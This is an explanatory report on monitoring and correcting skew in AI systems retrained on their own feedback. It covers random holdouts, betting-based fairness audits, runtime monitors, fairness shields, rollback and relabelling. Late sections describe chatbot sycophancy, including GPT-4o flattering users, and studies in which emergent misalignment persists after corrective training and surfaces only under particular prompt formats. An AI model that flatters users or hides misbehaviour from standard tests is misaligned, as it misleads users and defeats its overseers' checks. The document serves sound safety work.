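Outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether a program still worked three months later, are often the closest measure of what the developer wants. They come late, from business records or follow-up surveys. If a chatbot retrains every day and its team surveys users after 30 days, the team will have released 30 newer versions before the first answers come back. Outcomes also depend on many things besides the system, and the records show results only for the choices the system made.

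The usual solution to this last problem is to make a small share of decisions at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a long-running example from US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits returns that look suspicious, but it also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that helps select suspicious returns. It does not train that model on the targeted audits.

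Using past IRS data, Henderson and colleagues tested methods that use one set of audits both to find underpaid tax and to estimate its total. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found a lot of underpaid tax but gave a substantially biased estimate of the total. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that selects riskier returns more often but gives every return a known chance of selection, so that inverse-probability weighting can remove the bias.

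Random decisions harm different people in different fields. In lending, a randomly granted loan may hurt the borrower. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 micro-loans that a German lender granted without scoring the applicants. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of normally accepted loans. If 20% of normally accepted loans defaulted, that would mean about 275 extra defaults. The lender loses money on these defaults, and the borrowers may be left with debts and worse credit records.

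*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) defends some randomness in lending decisions because a lender with an imperfect model otherwise explores too little to improve it. The lender could limit the harm by keeping random loans small. Chien and colleagues also consider telling rejected applicants what they could change to be approved. This brings in new data without random approvals, but it works well only if the changes make applicants more likely to repay, not just more likely to be approved.

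In medicine, a random holdout deprives some patients of something that is probably useful. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk to about 63% of what it was. As with the Wisconsin pupils who received extra help, a model retrained on these women would underestimate their risk without aspirin. The researchers propose giving a random group the usual care without the score and retraining the model only on that group.

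A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more women without the current one. For a population of $N$ with $n$ people held out, the total expected harm is

$$k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $k_1$ is the expected harm per person without a score and $k_2(n)$ the expected harm with a score trained on $n$ people. If $k_2(n) = a/n + c$, the best size is $\sqrt{aN/(k_1-c)}$, so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated an optimum of 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. Both figures rest partly on synthetic data.

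They argue that going without a holdout can be the unethical choice, because errors in the score then affect everyone instead of a small group. The argument is persuasive about total harm if the true risks drift over time. It doesn't settle whether the women in the holdout should have to accept a higher risk for the benefit of later patients, or whether doctors need their consent.

In policing, randomness can impose a burden on people who have done nothing wrong. US courts generally regard random checkpoint searches as unreasonable because the police have no reason to suspect the particular person. Harcourt and Meares (2011) reply in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment* that most police suspicion falls on groups anyway, such as people who match a description. They propose that officers first identify a group in which everyone meets a minimum level of suspicion, then choose at random within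 it, which leaves less room for prejudice. As a measurement, this is incomplete because it provides no data on people below the minimum. The urn model only needs some patrols to be sent to random areas, which is much less intrusive than searching random people.

Keeping some users on an older version usually has fewer drawbacks for a chatbot. The developer can do this with a random 1% of users, as long as urgent safety fixes still reach them. After some months, the developer can ask these users and users of the current version to rate the same answers. If users of the current version like flattery more, the chatbot has probably changed their preferences.

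### Testing recommender systems offline

Offline evaluation of a recommender system replays old logs and checks how well a new version predicts what users clicked. Suppose users click 20% of the time on either of two songs, but the old system showed song A 900 times and song B 100 times. The log contains 180 clicks on A and 20 on B. A new version that always recommends A would match 90% of the clicks, and one that always recommends B 10%, even though live users would click on either song equally often.

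Inverse-probability weighting would correct this example, but it wouldn't show what happens after the new version has retrained on its own recommendations, or how users' tastes respond. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies were offline tests without model updates. It also cites simulations in which corrections for bias worked at first and failed after repeated retraining.

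Simulations can run for hundreds of rounds but depend on assumptions about users. Live tests use real people but rarely last long enough to show slow drift. Of the 24 simulated or live studies in the review, 54% measured only performance, and the live tests mostly relied on measures such as click rate. A live test judged by clicks includes the feedback loop but breaks the independence principle if the system also trains on clicks.

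### A sample plan for a chatbot retrained daily

Developers have no standard plan to copy. NIST (2026) reported on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI systems after release, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods. The illustrative plan below assumes a chatbot with a million users, 10,000 of whom stay on an older version.

| Measure | How often | Threshold for a review | Person responsible |
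|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rate and share of positive ratings, by device and type of user | Daily | Weekly average moves 3 points from the previous month | Data analyst |
| Repeated pairs on which raters make the same choice | Weekly | Below 75% | Head of rating |
| Reward gap for agreement on 400 sets of four matched answers | Every reward model update | Above 0.1 points | Reward model engineer |
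| False beliefs endorsed on 2,000 reference prompts | Every version | 3 points above the launch version | Evaluation lead, who can stop the release |
| The same rate on 1,000 sealed prompts | Monthly | Change since launch differs from the open set's by 4 points | Reviewer outside the training team |
| Users who regret following advice, in a survey after 30 days | Monthly | 3 points higher than among users of the older version | Head of user safety |

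Some readings will cross a threshold by chance, so a crossing starts a review and doesn't automatically trigger a rollback.

In the example with $\beta = 0.01$ a day, the ratings would look healthy throughout, but the reward gap of 0.405 would trigger a review on the first day. If nobody had written the matched answers, the change on the reference set would reach its threshold after about 35 days, provided the team kept comparing with the launch version. If the team instead switched to a newer version for comparison every 30 days, the difference would stay just under 3 points for five months, while agreement with mistaken users rose from 30% to 44%.

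## When is a measured shift large enough to act on?

A team that measures its chatbot every day will sometimes see a shift when nothing has changed. Under the sample plan, a 3-point rise on the reference set is enough to start a review, and chance alone would produce a rise that large on about seven days a year. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but would also delay the detection of real shifts. The team needs to set a limit on false alarms that holds for as long as the system runs and decide how large a real shift must be to matter.

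### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the analyst runs it once, on a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. Each further test on the growing data raises the overall chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good and researchers test the accumulating results at regular intervals.

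| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A team that tested daily for a year would fall between the last two rows. If it kept testing indefinitely, it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Online experiments have the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) reports false-alarm rates more than twice the intended level after 10,000 observations, a common size for web tests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random. An ordinary test, repeated after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a nonexistent effect in about 35% of the simulations. The rate was below 5% for an anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm limit holds however often the analyst checks the results.

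Medical researchers usually handle repeated looks at their data by planning the looks in advance and demanding stronger evidence at each one. Pocock's correction lowers the 5% significance level to 1.58% for five looks and about 1% for ten. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an example, tumours had shrunk by the fifth look in 34% of patients on one drug combination and 53% on the other. That difference passes an ordinary 5% test but not the corrected one, so Pocock calls it interesting but inconclusive. *Sequential Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, describes more flexible versions that let researchers change the number and timing of looks, as long as the results so far don't influence when they look. But these methods are still designed around a final analysis, and a chatbot that retrains indefinitely doesn't have one.

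### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer an anytime-valid test for systems that are already in use. It tracks the wealth of a notional gambler who suspects that a system treats two groups differently. The gambler starts with 1 and, before each new pair of decisions, one from each group, places a bet $\lambda_t$ between −1 and 1. If $\hat{Y}_t^0$ and $\hat{Y}_t^1$ are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the wealth becomes

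$$K_t = K_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}_t^0 - \hat{Y}_t^1)\big)$$

A positive bet wins when the system approves the person from the first group and refuses the person from the second. It loses in the opposite case, and the gambler's wealth stays the same if both get the same decision. The alarm sounds when that wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the threshold is 20.

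If the approval rates are equal, the difference is zero on average and no bet has an advantage, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ on average, which is impossible in a fair game where wealth can't fall below zero. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The 5% limit covers the whole game, so the auditor can check after every pair and stop at any time.

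Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other, and the gambler always bets 0.4. In 36% of pairs, only the first applicant gets a loan and wealth grows by a factor of 1.4. In 16%, only the second does and wealth shrinks to 0.6 of what it was. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows on average by

$$0.36 \ln 1.4 + 0.16 \ln 0.6 \approx 0.0394$$

per pair. Since $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, this average growth reaches the alarm after about 76 pairs. Luck matters a great deal, though, and roughly one audit in ten would need more than twice as many.

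Small differences take much longer to detect. With approval rates of 52% and 48%, the best fixed bet is about 0.08, and the expected growth reaches the alarm threshold only after about 1,870 pairs. A gap one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as much data.

A real auditor doesn't know the rates or even which group is at a disadvantage. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a bet of zero and adjust it after every pair, keeping it between -0.5 and 0.5. This doesn't affect the false-alarm limit, because each bet depends only on earlier pairs. If the budget runs out before an alarm, the auditor can draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm if wealth is at least $U/\alpha$. A wealth of 10 would then give a 50% chance of an alarm. The auditor can do this only once, and only if no more data will follow.

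### From detectable to important

With enough data, a test of exact equality will detect any lasting difference, even one too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues therefore also give a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$, in which the gambler splits the starting wealth between two games. One pays out if the first group's rate exceeds the second's by more than $\varepsilon$, the other if the reverse is true. For the first game, the multiplier is

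$$1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}_t^0 - \hat{Y}_t^1 - \varepsilon)$$

If both games start from 1, an alarm requires either one to reach 40, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. For the bank with rates of 60% and 40%, a tolerance of 10 points and a bet of 0.2 would raise the expected wait from 76 pairs to about 364. In return, an alarm would be evidence that the gap is larger than 10 points, which is a better reason to intervene than evidence that it isn't zero.

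A team has to choose its own tolerance, because mathematics alone can't determine it. The team might accept a 3-point increase in agreement about film trivia but not in agreement about drug doses. It also has to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from delay. Reducing the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% raises the alarm level from 20 to 100, and reaching that level in the original example takes about 117 pairs instead of 76. A team could therefore pause updates at 20, since a pause does fairly little harm, and wait for 100 before taking a more drastic step. Pocock points out that doctors won't accept a significance test as the only reason to stop a trial, because they also consider earlier experience and evidence from elsewhere. It seems right for a team running a chatbot to consider these too.

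The two groups can be sets of answers instead of people. To look for growing sycophancy, an auditor could compare the launch version's answers with the current version's. If agreement with mistaken users had risen from 30% to 39%, an auditor using a bet of 0.2 would expect to detect the rise after about 335 pairs of answers.

### Results on three datasets

Chugg and colleagues tried their betting test on credit default, US census and health insurance data, using models that were unfair by one common definition. The gap between groups was about 3 percentage points for the credit data and about 6 for the insurance data. They compared the betting test with a standard permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. They ran the permutation test on each new batch of data, either at the same significance level every time or with a correction for repeated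 testing.

The betting test kept its false-alarm rate within the limit and almost always raised the alarm soonest for a given false-alarm rate. The permutation test with the correction was slower than the betting test. Without the correction, it was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%.

On the census data, the researchers also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, as might happen when a developer retrains a model. All the tests took longer to react. The betting test still kept false alarms within its limit, but even the corrected permutation test sometimes had more than it should, because shuffling is valid only if the order of the data doesn't matter.

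This is good evidence that the method works as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence about how it would work in practice, because the data were public benchmarks and the researchers knew which models were unfair. Companies already use anytime-valid methods in ordinary product tests. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) checked such methods on 10,000 simulated comparisons of two identical versions. Their false-alarm rates were below 5%, while the rate for repeated ordinary tests climbed towards 100%. A live fairness audit would be harder than a product test, because the auditor would also have to obtain data on outcomes and group membership.

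### Monitors that keep an estimate

An alarm doesn't show how large the gap is now. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that update an estimate, with an error margin, after every decision. The monitors work even when the decisions change the population. In the paper's lending example, a borrower's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after a default, so each event moves the average score of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$.

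A plain average of all the scores seen so far would mix old conditions with new ones. The monitor instead subtracts from each score the changes that the group's average had undergone by then. This turns every observation into an estimate of the starting average. It averages these estimates and adds the changes back:

$$\hat{E}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(x_s - \sum_{r=1}^{s-1}\Delta_r\Big) + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Delta_s$$

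Here $x_s$ is the score of the $s$-th person observed and $\Delta_r$ is the change that event $r$ caused. If the corrected scores average 5.2 and the changes add up to 0.4, the estimate of the current average is 5.6. The monitor makes this estimate for both groups and reports the difference.

In simulations, the estimates followed the true gap closely, and each update took about 3 microseconds. The monitor also showed a delayed effect of a fairness rule. A bank that pursued only profit eventually had a fairer distribution of scores than one that also gave equal chances to applicants who would repay.

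Henzinger and colleagues assume that outcomes arrive at once and that the exact effect of each one on the average is known. If a default subtracted two points instead of the assumed one, the estimate would drift further from the truth with every default while the reported margin kept shrinking. Nobody knows how much one flattering answer from a chatbot changes a user's taste for flattery, so this type of monitor can't yet be used to track that change.

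Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, review this research and distinguish two guarantees that a monitor can offer. One is that the margin contains the true value with 95% probability at any particular moment. Such a monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever. The stronger guarantee is a 95% probability that the margin contains the true value at every moment. For a fixed approval rate, their formulas give these margins in percentage points:

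| Decisions observed | Margin valid at one moment | Margin valid at all moments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 | ±28.2 |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±9.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±3.1 |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 | ±1.0 |

A team that wants to act as soon as the margin excludes an acceptable value needs the margins in the last column, which are a little more than twice as wide. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors of both kinds for systems that move between states with fixed but unknown probabilities. Each update took less than a millisecond.

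Any forecast depends on assumptions about how the system can change. Cano and colleagues point out that a process that has produced only zeros could produce only ones from now on, so no monitor can determine the long-run average of an arbitrary system. If a system approves 90% of applicants for a long time and then 10% for equally long, a monitor that assumes a constant rate will report the wrong long-run average with high confidence during the first period.

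### What ordinary drift detectors miss

Many companies already run drift detectors, programs that compare recent data with older data and signal when the two differ. A detector might track the length and subject of prompts, the distribution of the model's scores or the share of positive ratings. It works without a definition of fairness or good behaviour, so it is easy to set up and useful for finding broken data feeds.

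A change in the data can be harmless. When students return in September, a drift detector may flag a large increase in homework prompts, even if the answers are as good as before. It may also fail to detect that a chatbot is becoming more sycophantic, because the prompts haven't changed and users still like the answers. A system that was skewed from the start may show no drift.

Some detectors track the model's error rate instead, so an alarm means that performance has worsened, provided the labels used to count errors don't share the bias in users' ratings. The betting test and the fairness monitors also need sound labels, but someone has to specify which difference would be bad before the monitoring starts. It makes sense to use drift detectors to find changes worth investigating and the other methods to decide whether those changes are harmful.

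### Slow drift

A long period with no difference between the groups can delay a betting alarm. If both groups have approval rates of 50% and the gambler keeps betting 0.4 of its wealth, the logarithm of that wealth falls by about 0.044 per pair. After 400 pairs, the wealth is almost gone. If the rates then changed to 60% and 40%, the gambler would need about 520 more pairs to bring its wealth to 20, compared with about 76 if the rates had differed from the start.

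Adaptive bets reduce this problem because they stay near zero while there is no gap. In one of Chugg and colleagues' simulations, two groups had equal rates for 100 steps before one rate began to climb gradually, and the gambler's wealth then grew. The researchers also prove that the alarm will eventually sound if the gap never falls back towards zero, but a gap that opens and then closes may never trigger it. Their limit on the expected delay leaves out constant factors, so the test could still be slow after a very long period without a gap.

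If the team started a new game every month, each with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, up to 46% of years could have at least one false alarm. Raising the alarm level in each game from 20 to 240 would bring the yearly limit back to 5%, but the original example would then need about 139 pairs.

### Late and missing outcomes

Late outcomes can distort a comparison as well as delay it. Three months after a bank makes a batch of one-year loans, some borrowers may have defaulted, but few will have finished repaying. If the bank analysed only the loans with a known outcome, nearly all of them would be defaults. Pocock recommends a fixed waiting period for a similar problem in cancer trials, where tumours can take weeks to respond. An analyst who gives every patient three months to respond gets a fair comparison, but each analysis comes three months later, and more patients enter the trial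 in the meantime. A chatbot team that surveys users after 30 days faces the same trade-off between fairness and speed.

Chugg and colleagues use inverse-probability weighting to extend their test to samples that over-represent certain people. The gambler then has to bet less, so that one heavily weighted case can't push wealth below zero, which delays the alarm. When the researchers sampled the insurance data unevenly by region, the test took longer but still did better than permutation tests on an even sample. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so unless it approves some applicants at random, it can compare approval rates but not how it treats people who would have repaid.

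### Many measures and small groups

Watching many measures raises the same problem as repeated testing. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm limit, could produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Dividing a single 5% allowance among the tests solves this and increases the waiting time only modestly, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the alarm level. Pocock suggests instead choosing one main measure in advance and treating the rest as an informal check.

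To test several groups, Chugg and colleagues compare each group only with the next in a list. Ten groups then need nine games instead of 45, each with an alarm level of 180. This works well if one group stands out. But if approval rates rise evenly along the list from 40% to 60%, neighbours differ by only 2.2 percentage points, and each game is expected to take about 10,500 pairs to reach its alarm level. Playing all 45 games would raise the alarm level to 900, but the game between the first and last groups should reach it after about 173 pairs.

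Gaps affecting small groups are harder to detect because no method can replace missing data. If a group supplies one usable case a day, a 20-point gap takes about two and a half months to find and a 4-point gap about five years. Chugg and colleagues let the gambler wait for a case from the rarer group, then bet by comparing it with the average of the other group's recent cases. This reduces the noise and could roughly halve those times, but a chatbot could still harm a small minority of its users for years before the evidence was conclusive. A team may have to act on weaker evidence for such groups, or write test cases instead of waiting for live ones.

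### When the model changes the outcomes

A model can also alter the evidence the team uses to judge it. In the earlier example of the bank whose predictions caused half of the defaults, a test that compared predictions with outcomes would never detect a problem. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor can correct for such effects if someone knows their size. If nobody does, the auditor needs a group of people the model hasn't affected, such as a random holdout, which can serve as one of the two groups in the betting test.

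Monitoring can also change behaviour. Pocock warns that doctors who keep seeing interim results may treat later patients differently, and advises some secrecy. A training team that watches a fairness estimate every day may likewise start adjusting the model to improve the estimate.

### Forcing decisions back into range

A program can overrule decisions, rather than only issue warnings, whenever a fairness measure is about to leave its permitted range. Researchers call such a program an enforcer or shield. Cano and colleagues' 2025 review describes a very simple one, which approves the next applicant if the approval rate so far is at or below the target and refuses them otherwise. It keeps the rate close to the target, but without considering the merits of any application.

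In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) describe a program, called a shield, that overrules a model's decisions to guarantee a fair result by a deadline. Each change carries a penalty, and the shield aims for the lowest expected total. Working backwards from the last decision, it calculates the expected penalty of finishing within the fairness limit for each possible count of applicants and approvals in each group. It then overrules a decision only if that lowers the expected total. Across several datasets and training methods, models without a shield broke the limit on differences in approval rates in 44% of cases, and the limit on differences among applicants with good outcomes in 65%. Models with a shield never broke either limit.

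With a limit of 10 points, equalising approval rates lowered accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points, but equalising them among applicants with good outcomes lowered it by more than 50 points for gender in a German credit dataset. This second rule also assumes that the shield learns the true outcome after every decision, even for people the system has refused.

Fairness in each period doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Suppose that in one month a bank refuses all 100 applicants, of whom 1 belongs to group A and 99 to group B. The next month it approves all 100, of whom 99 belong to A and 1 to B. The bank has treated the groups equally each month, but overall it has approved 99% of group A and 1% of group B. A shield that recalculates its plan each period can account for earlier decisions, but it stops intervening when one group is too rare to make the guarantee possible.

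These shields switch abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) makes the correction gradual by reversing unhelpful decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the running average moves away from a chosen point. In the paper's example, a website divides advertising space between two companies that bid equally, so each should get half. If the underlying system favours one company 65% of the time, the shield has to reverse 15% of all decisions in the long run to restore an even split. The method can estimate an unknown but fixed rate as it goes. If the rate keeps changing, as it would with frequent retraining, the shield can at best keep the average within a range.

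All these results come from simulations, some of which simulated decisions by models trained on real data. Shields also work much better for yes-or-no decisions than for chatbot answers, because a program can change a refusal to an approval, but reversing a flattering answer doesn't make it truthful. Even for a bank, a shield changes the decisions without changing the model's learned preference.

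## How can a skew be corrected once it is found?

The team should first stop further updates, because the system may still be learning from the faulty feedback. Changing what a model has learned takes longer than overruling its decisions, so the team should also limit the harm with a temporary change and, if possible, return to an older version. It can then look for the cause, repair the feedback, retrain the model, and test the result on independent data before letting the system learn again.

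### Stopping, containing and rolling back

Pausing updates usually does little harm, and the team can keep collecting feedback during the pause. The team should store this feedback separately, because users are reacting to a skewed model.

The quickest way to limit harm from a chatbot is usually to add an instruction before every conversation, as OpenAI did against the flattery in GPT-4o and the goblins in GPT-5.5. The learned preference stays in place, so the behaviour can return as soon as someone removes the instruction. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the goblin instruction. A credit model can't be given such instructions, but a bank can have its staff handle the affected applications.

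A team rolling back a model mainly has to decide how far back to go. In the worked example where agreement with mistaken users rose from 30% to 76% in five rounds, going back one version would leave it at 68%. Only the launch version would restore 30%, but returning to it would also lose every improvement made since. OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-4o and settled on a version that was itself sycophantic. Running each saved version on the reference set would show where the skew began. The team also has to withdraw the reward model that caused the skew, or the next round of training will bring it back.

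Rollback can fail even if the old version was sound, because it doesn't undo the AI's effect on its users. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that people can keep making a biased AI's errors after they stop using it. Suppose the flattering chatbot had raised the raters' preference for agreement from 60% to 70%. If training resumed on their ratings, the restored version would go from 30% agreement to 84% in three rounds.

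Restoring a model's old parameters does not undo changes in the data. Logs from the skewed period contain the skewed model's answers, and a new version trained on them could learn the same habits. Some chatbots also keep notes about their users or search stored documents, and restoring the parameters doesn't alter either. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing unwanted influence, warns that testing a model is not enough to establish that the influence is gone from such external stores or from later updates.

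### Finding the cause

The most direct method is to repeat the faulty update, removing one signal at a time, and measure each result on the reference set. In the earlier illustration of the GPT-4o update, flattering answers started 0.09 points behind, and two changes each added 0.06. Removing either change from the finished update puts flattering answers behind again, which correctly shows that both changes contributed.

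Removing signals one at a time can also mislead the team. If each change had added 0.12 points, either would have been enough to put flattery ahead, so removing one would not have fixed the problem. The team might then wrongly conclude that neither caused it. To rule this out, the team also has to remove signals in pairs, which for five signals means 15 training runs instead of 5.

OpenAI found the source of its model's mentions of goblins with fewer resources, by checking which reward signal favoured them in outputs the model had already produced in training. This method works only if the team knows which trait to look for.

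If the fault lies in human ratings, the team can try to trace it to individual labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how the reward model's error on a small trusted set would change if one training comparison $d_i$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

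Here $\nabla \ell(d_i)$ describes how the error on that comparison responds to small changes in the model's parameters, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ does the same for the trusted set, and $H$ measures the curvature of the training error. A positive result means the comparison makes the reward model worse on the trusted set. The researchers compressed the data needed for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the total for 15,000 comparisons from 2.4 terabytes to less than 4 gigabytes.

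To test the method, Min and colleagues changed about 4% of the labels in a training set to favour sycophantic answers. Using only 171 trusted comparisons, the method detected the changed labels better than GPT-4o and several standard outlier detectors. They then applied it to the original labels and asked people to check 100 of those it flagged. The checkers judged 47 to be wrong, so deleting every flagged label would have removed slightly more sound labels than bad ones.

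The result also depends on who built the trusted set. If its builders liked flattery, the method would flag the honest labels. Even correctly identifying bad labels may not be enough, since removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help with OLMo 3.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Suitable repair | Unsuitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven sampling | Inverse-probability weighting, or random exploration where data are missing | More data from the same source, with the same gaps |
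| Raters who lean one way | Independent labels, or a correction to the score | Reweighting raters who all share the bias |
| Discarded examples | Restoring them with their real outcomes | Giving more weight to the examples that remain |
| Disputed values | A decision by people about whose judgment counts | An average that hides the disagreement |

The most tempting mistake is to reweight records that are themselves false. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, explain the difference mathematically. Take an outcome such as fraud, and people in group $a$ who share the same traits. Let $p$ be the true probability of the outcome among them, and let $q$ be its probability in the recorded data. If the records are accurate but some kinds of case are more likely to be recorded, then

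$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \delta_a\, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds are wrong by the same factor $\delta_a$ throughout the group, so weighting can correct them. If some outcomes are recorded wrongly, the relation is instead

$$q = (1-m_a)\,p + f_a\,(1-p)$$

where $m_a$ is the share of the group's true cases that the records miss, and $f_a$ is the share of its other members whom the records wrongly count as cases. Correcting this requires knowing both error rates, and the formula holds only if they are the same for everyone in the group.

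Favier and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model that selected people for audits treated foreign nationals as a higher risk, and much of its data came from citizens' tips. Suppose 2% of claimants in every group commit fraud, but the odds of fraud in the records are three times too high for foreign nationals because neighbours report them more readily. If every tip is true, counting each recorded fraud case involving a foreign national as a third of a case restores the correct odds.

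Now suppose that all the real fraud is on record, but false tips also mark 4% of honest foreign claimants as fraudsters, and most of those wrongly marked send money abroad. The recorded fraud rate among foreigners is then 5.9%. An analyst could give the fraud cases recorded among foreigners less weight until the rate fell to 2%, the same as for everyone else. But about two-thirds of the people recorded as fraudsters would still be innocent, and the model would still learn to treat sending money abroad as a sign of fraud. To fix this, someone has to investigate the cases and correct the records.

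Reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others, can sometimes help with false labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that it works under one simple model of labelling bias, and that requiring equal approval rates or equal error rates does not. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also uses reweighting to correct for biased labels, leaving the labels themselves unchanged. Both methods assume that the labels are distorted in a particular way, and a team would need some independently checked cases to test that assumption.

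Independent labels are the most reliable way to correct a chatbot whose raters like flattery, and the team may not need to replace every rating. If users choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and specialists choose it 10% of the time, replacing a fifth of the users' comparisons with specialists' brings the pooled rate to 50%, so agreeing answers no longer have an advantage. Replacing two-fifths lowers the rate to 40%, which puts correct answers about 0.41 points ahead in score. If labels are too expensive, the team can subtract a penalty from the score of agreeing answers, provided it can detect them reliably.

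Restoring discarded examples is easy when the outcome is known, as when Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures, but much harder when nobody observed the outcome. Kozodoi and colleagues tried inferring whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid and adding those applicants to the training data. This improved the credit model only modestly on data from a randomised trial. Correcting the evaluation helped more, with an estimated profit gain of about 8% when the lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

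People have to settle disputed values before any of this work can begin. Favier and colleagues compare two ideas of a fair world. In one, favourable outcomes are equally common in every group. In the other, people with the same relevant traits have the same chance of a favourable outcome, so groups may differ overall. Data can sometimes rule out an assumption but can't show which kind of fairness people ought to want. For a chatbot, someone similarly has to decide whether a user's taste, a specialist's judgment or a published policy should settle a disagreement, and record the choice so that others can challenge it.

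### Evidence from recommender systems

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* excluded methods tested only on old logs, because a repair that works once may fail after retraining. It screened 347 papers and kept 24, all published between 2019 and 2025. Of those, 22 were about recommender systems.

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Changing the learning problem, for example the reward | 6 |
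| Reweighting data during training | 5 |
| Adjusting the finished recommendations | 3 |
| Modelling causes and effects | 2 |
| Penalising unwanted patterns during training | 2 |
| Adding a separate component | 2 |
| Other methods, one study each | 4 |

Fourteen studies in the review used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. Of the ten with live tests, only three measured fairness. The review found no tests of relabelling, the most obvious way to correct false records, or of adversarial learning, which uses a second model to detect the bias during training. The studies also didn't share a simulator or a set of measures, so readers can't tell from their results which method works best. Seventeen had at least one author from industry, which may help explain why so many measured success by clicks.

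### Training the skew out

If no clean version of the model exists, the team can try to correct the current one with further training. The most relevant experiments tried to reverse emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault spreads to unrelated behaviour.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The paper warns that light training may not reverse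 other kinds of misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on such rapid recoveries. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

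A skew can also survive correction on prompts that standard tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After training on the most chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. Misaligned answers were ten times as common, at 0.41%, when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers would include no misaligned ones about two times in three.

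Diluting the bad data hid much more misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the Python instruction was added. A chatbot trained on mostly sound ratings might likewise flatter users only in conversations that resemble those where flattery earned high ratings.

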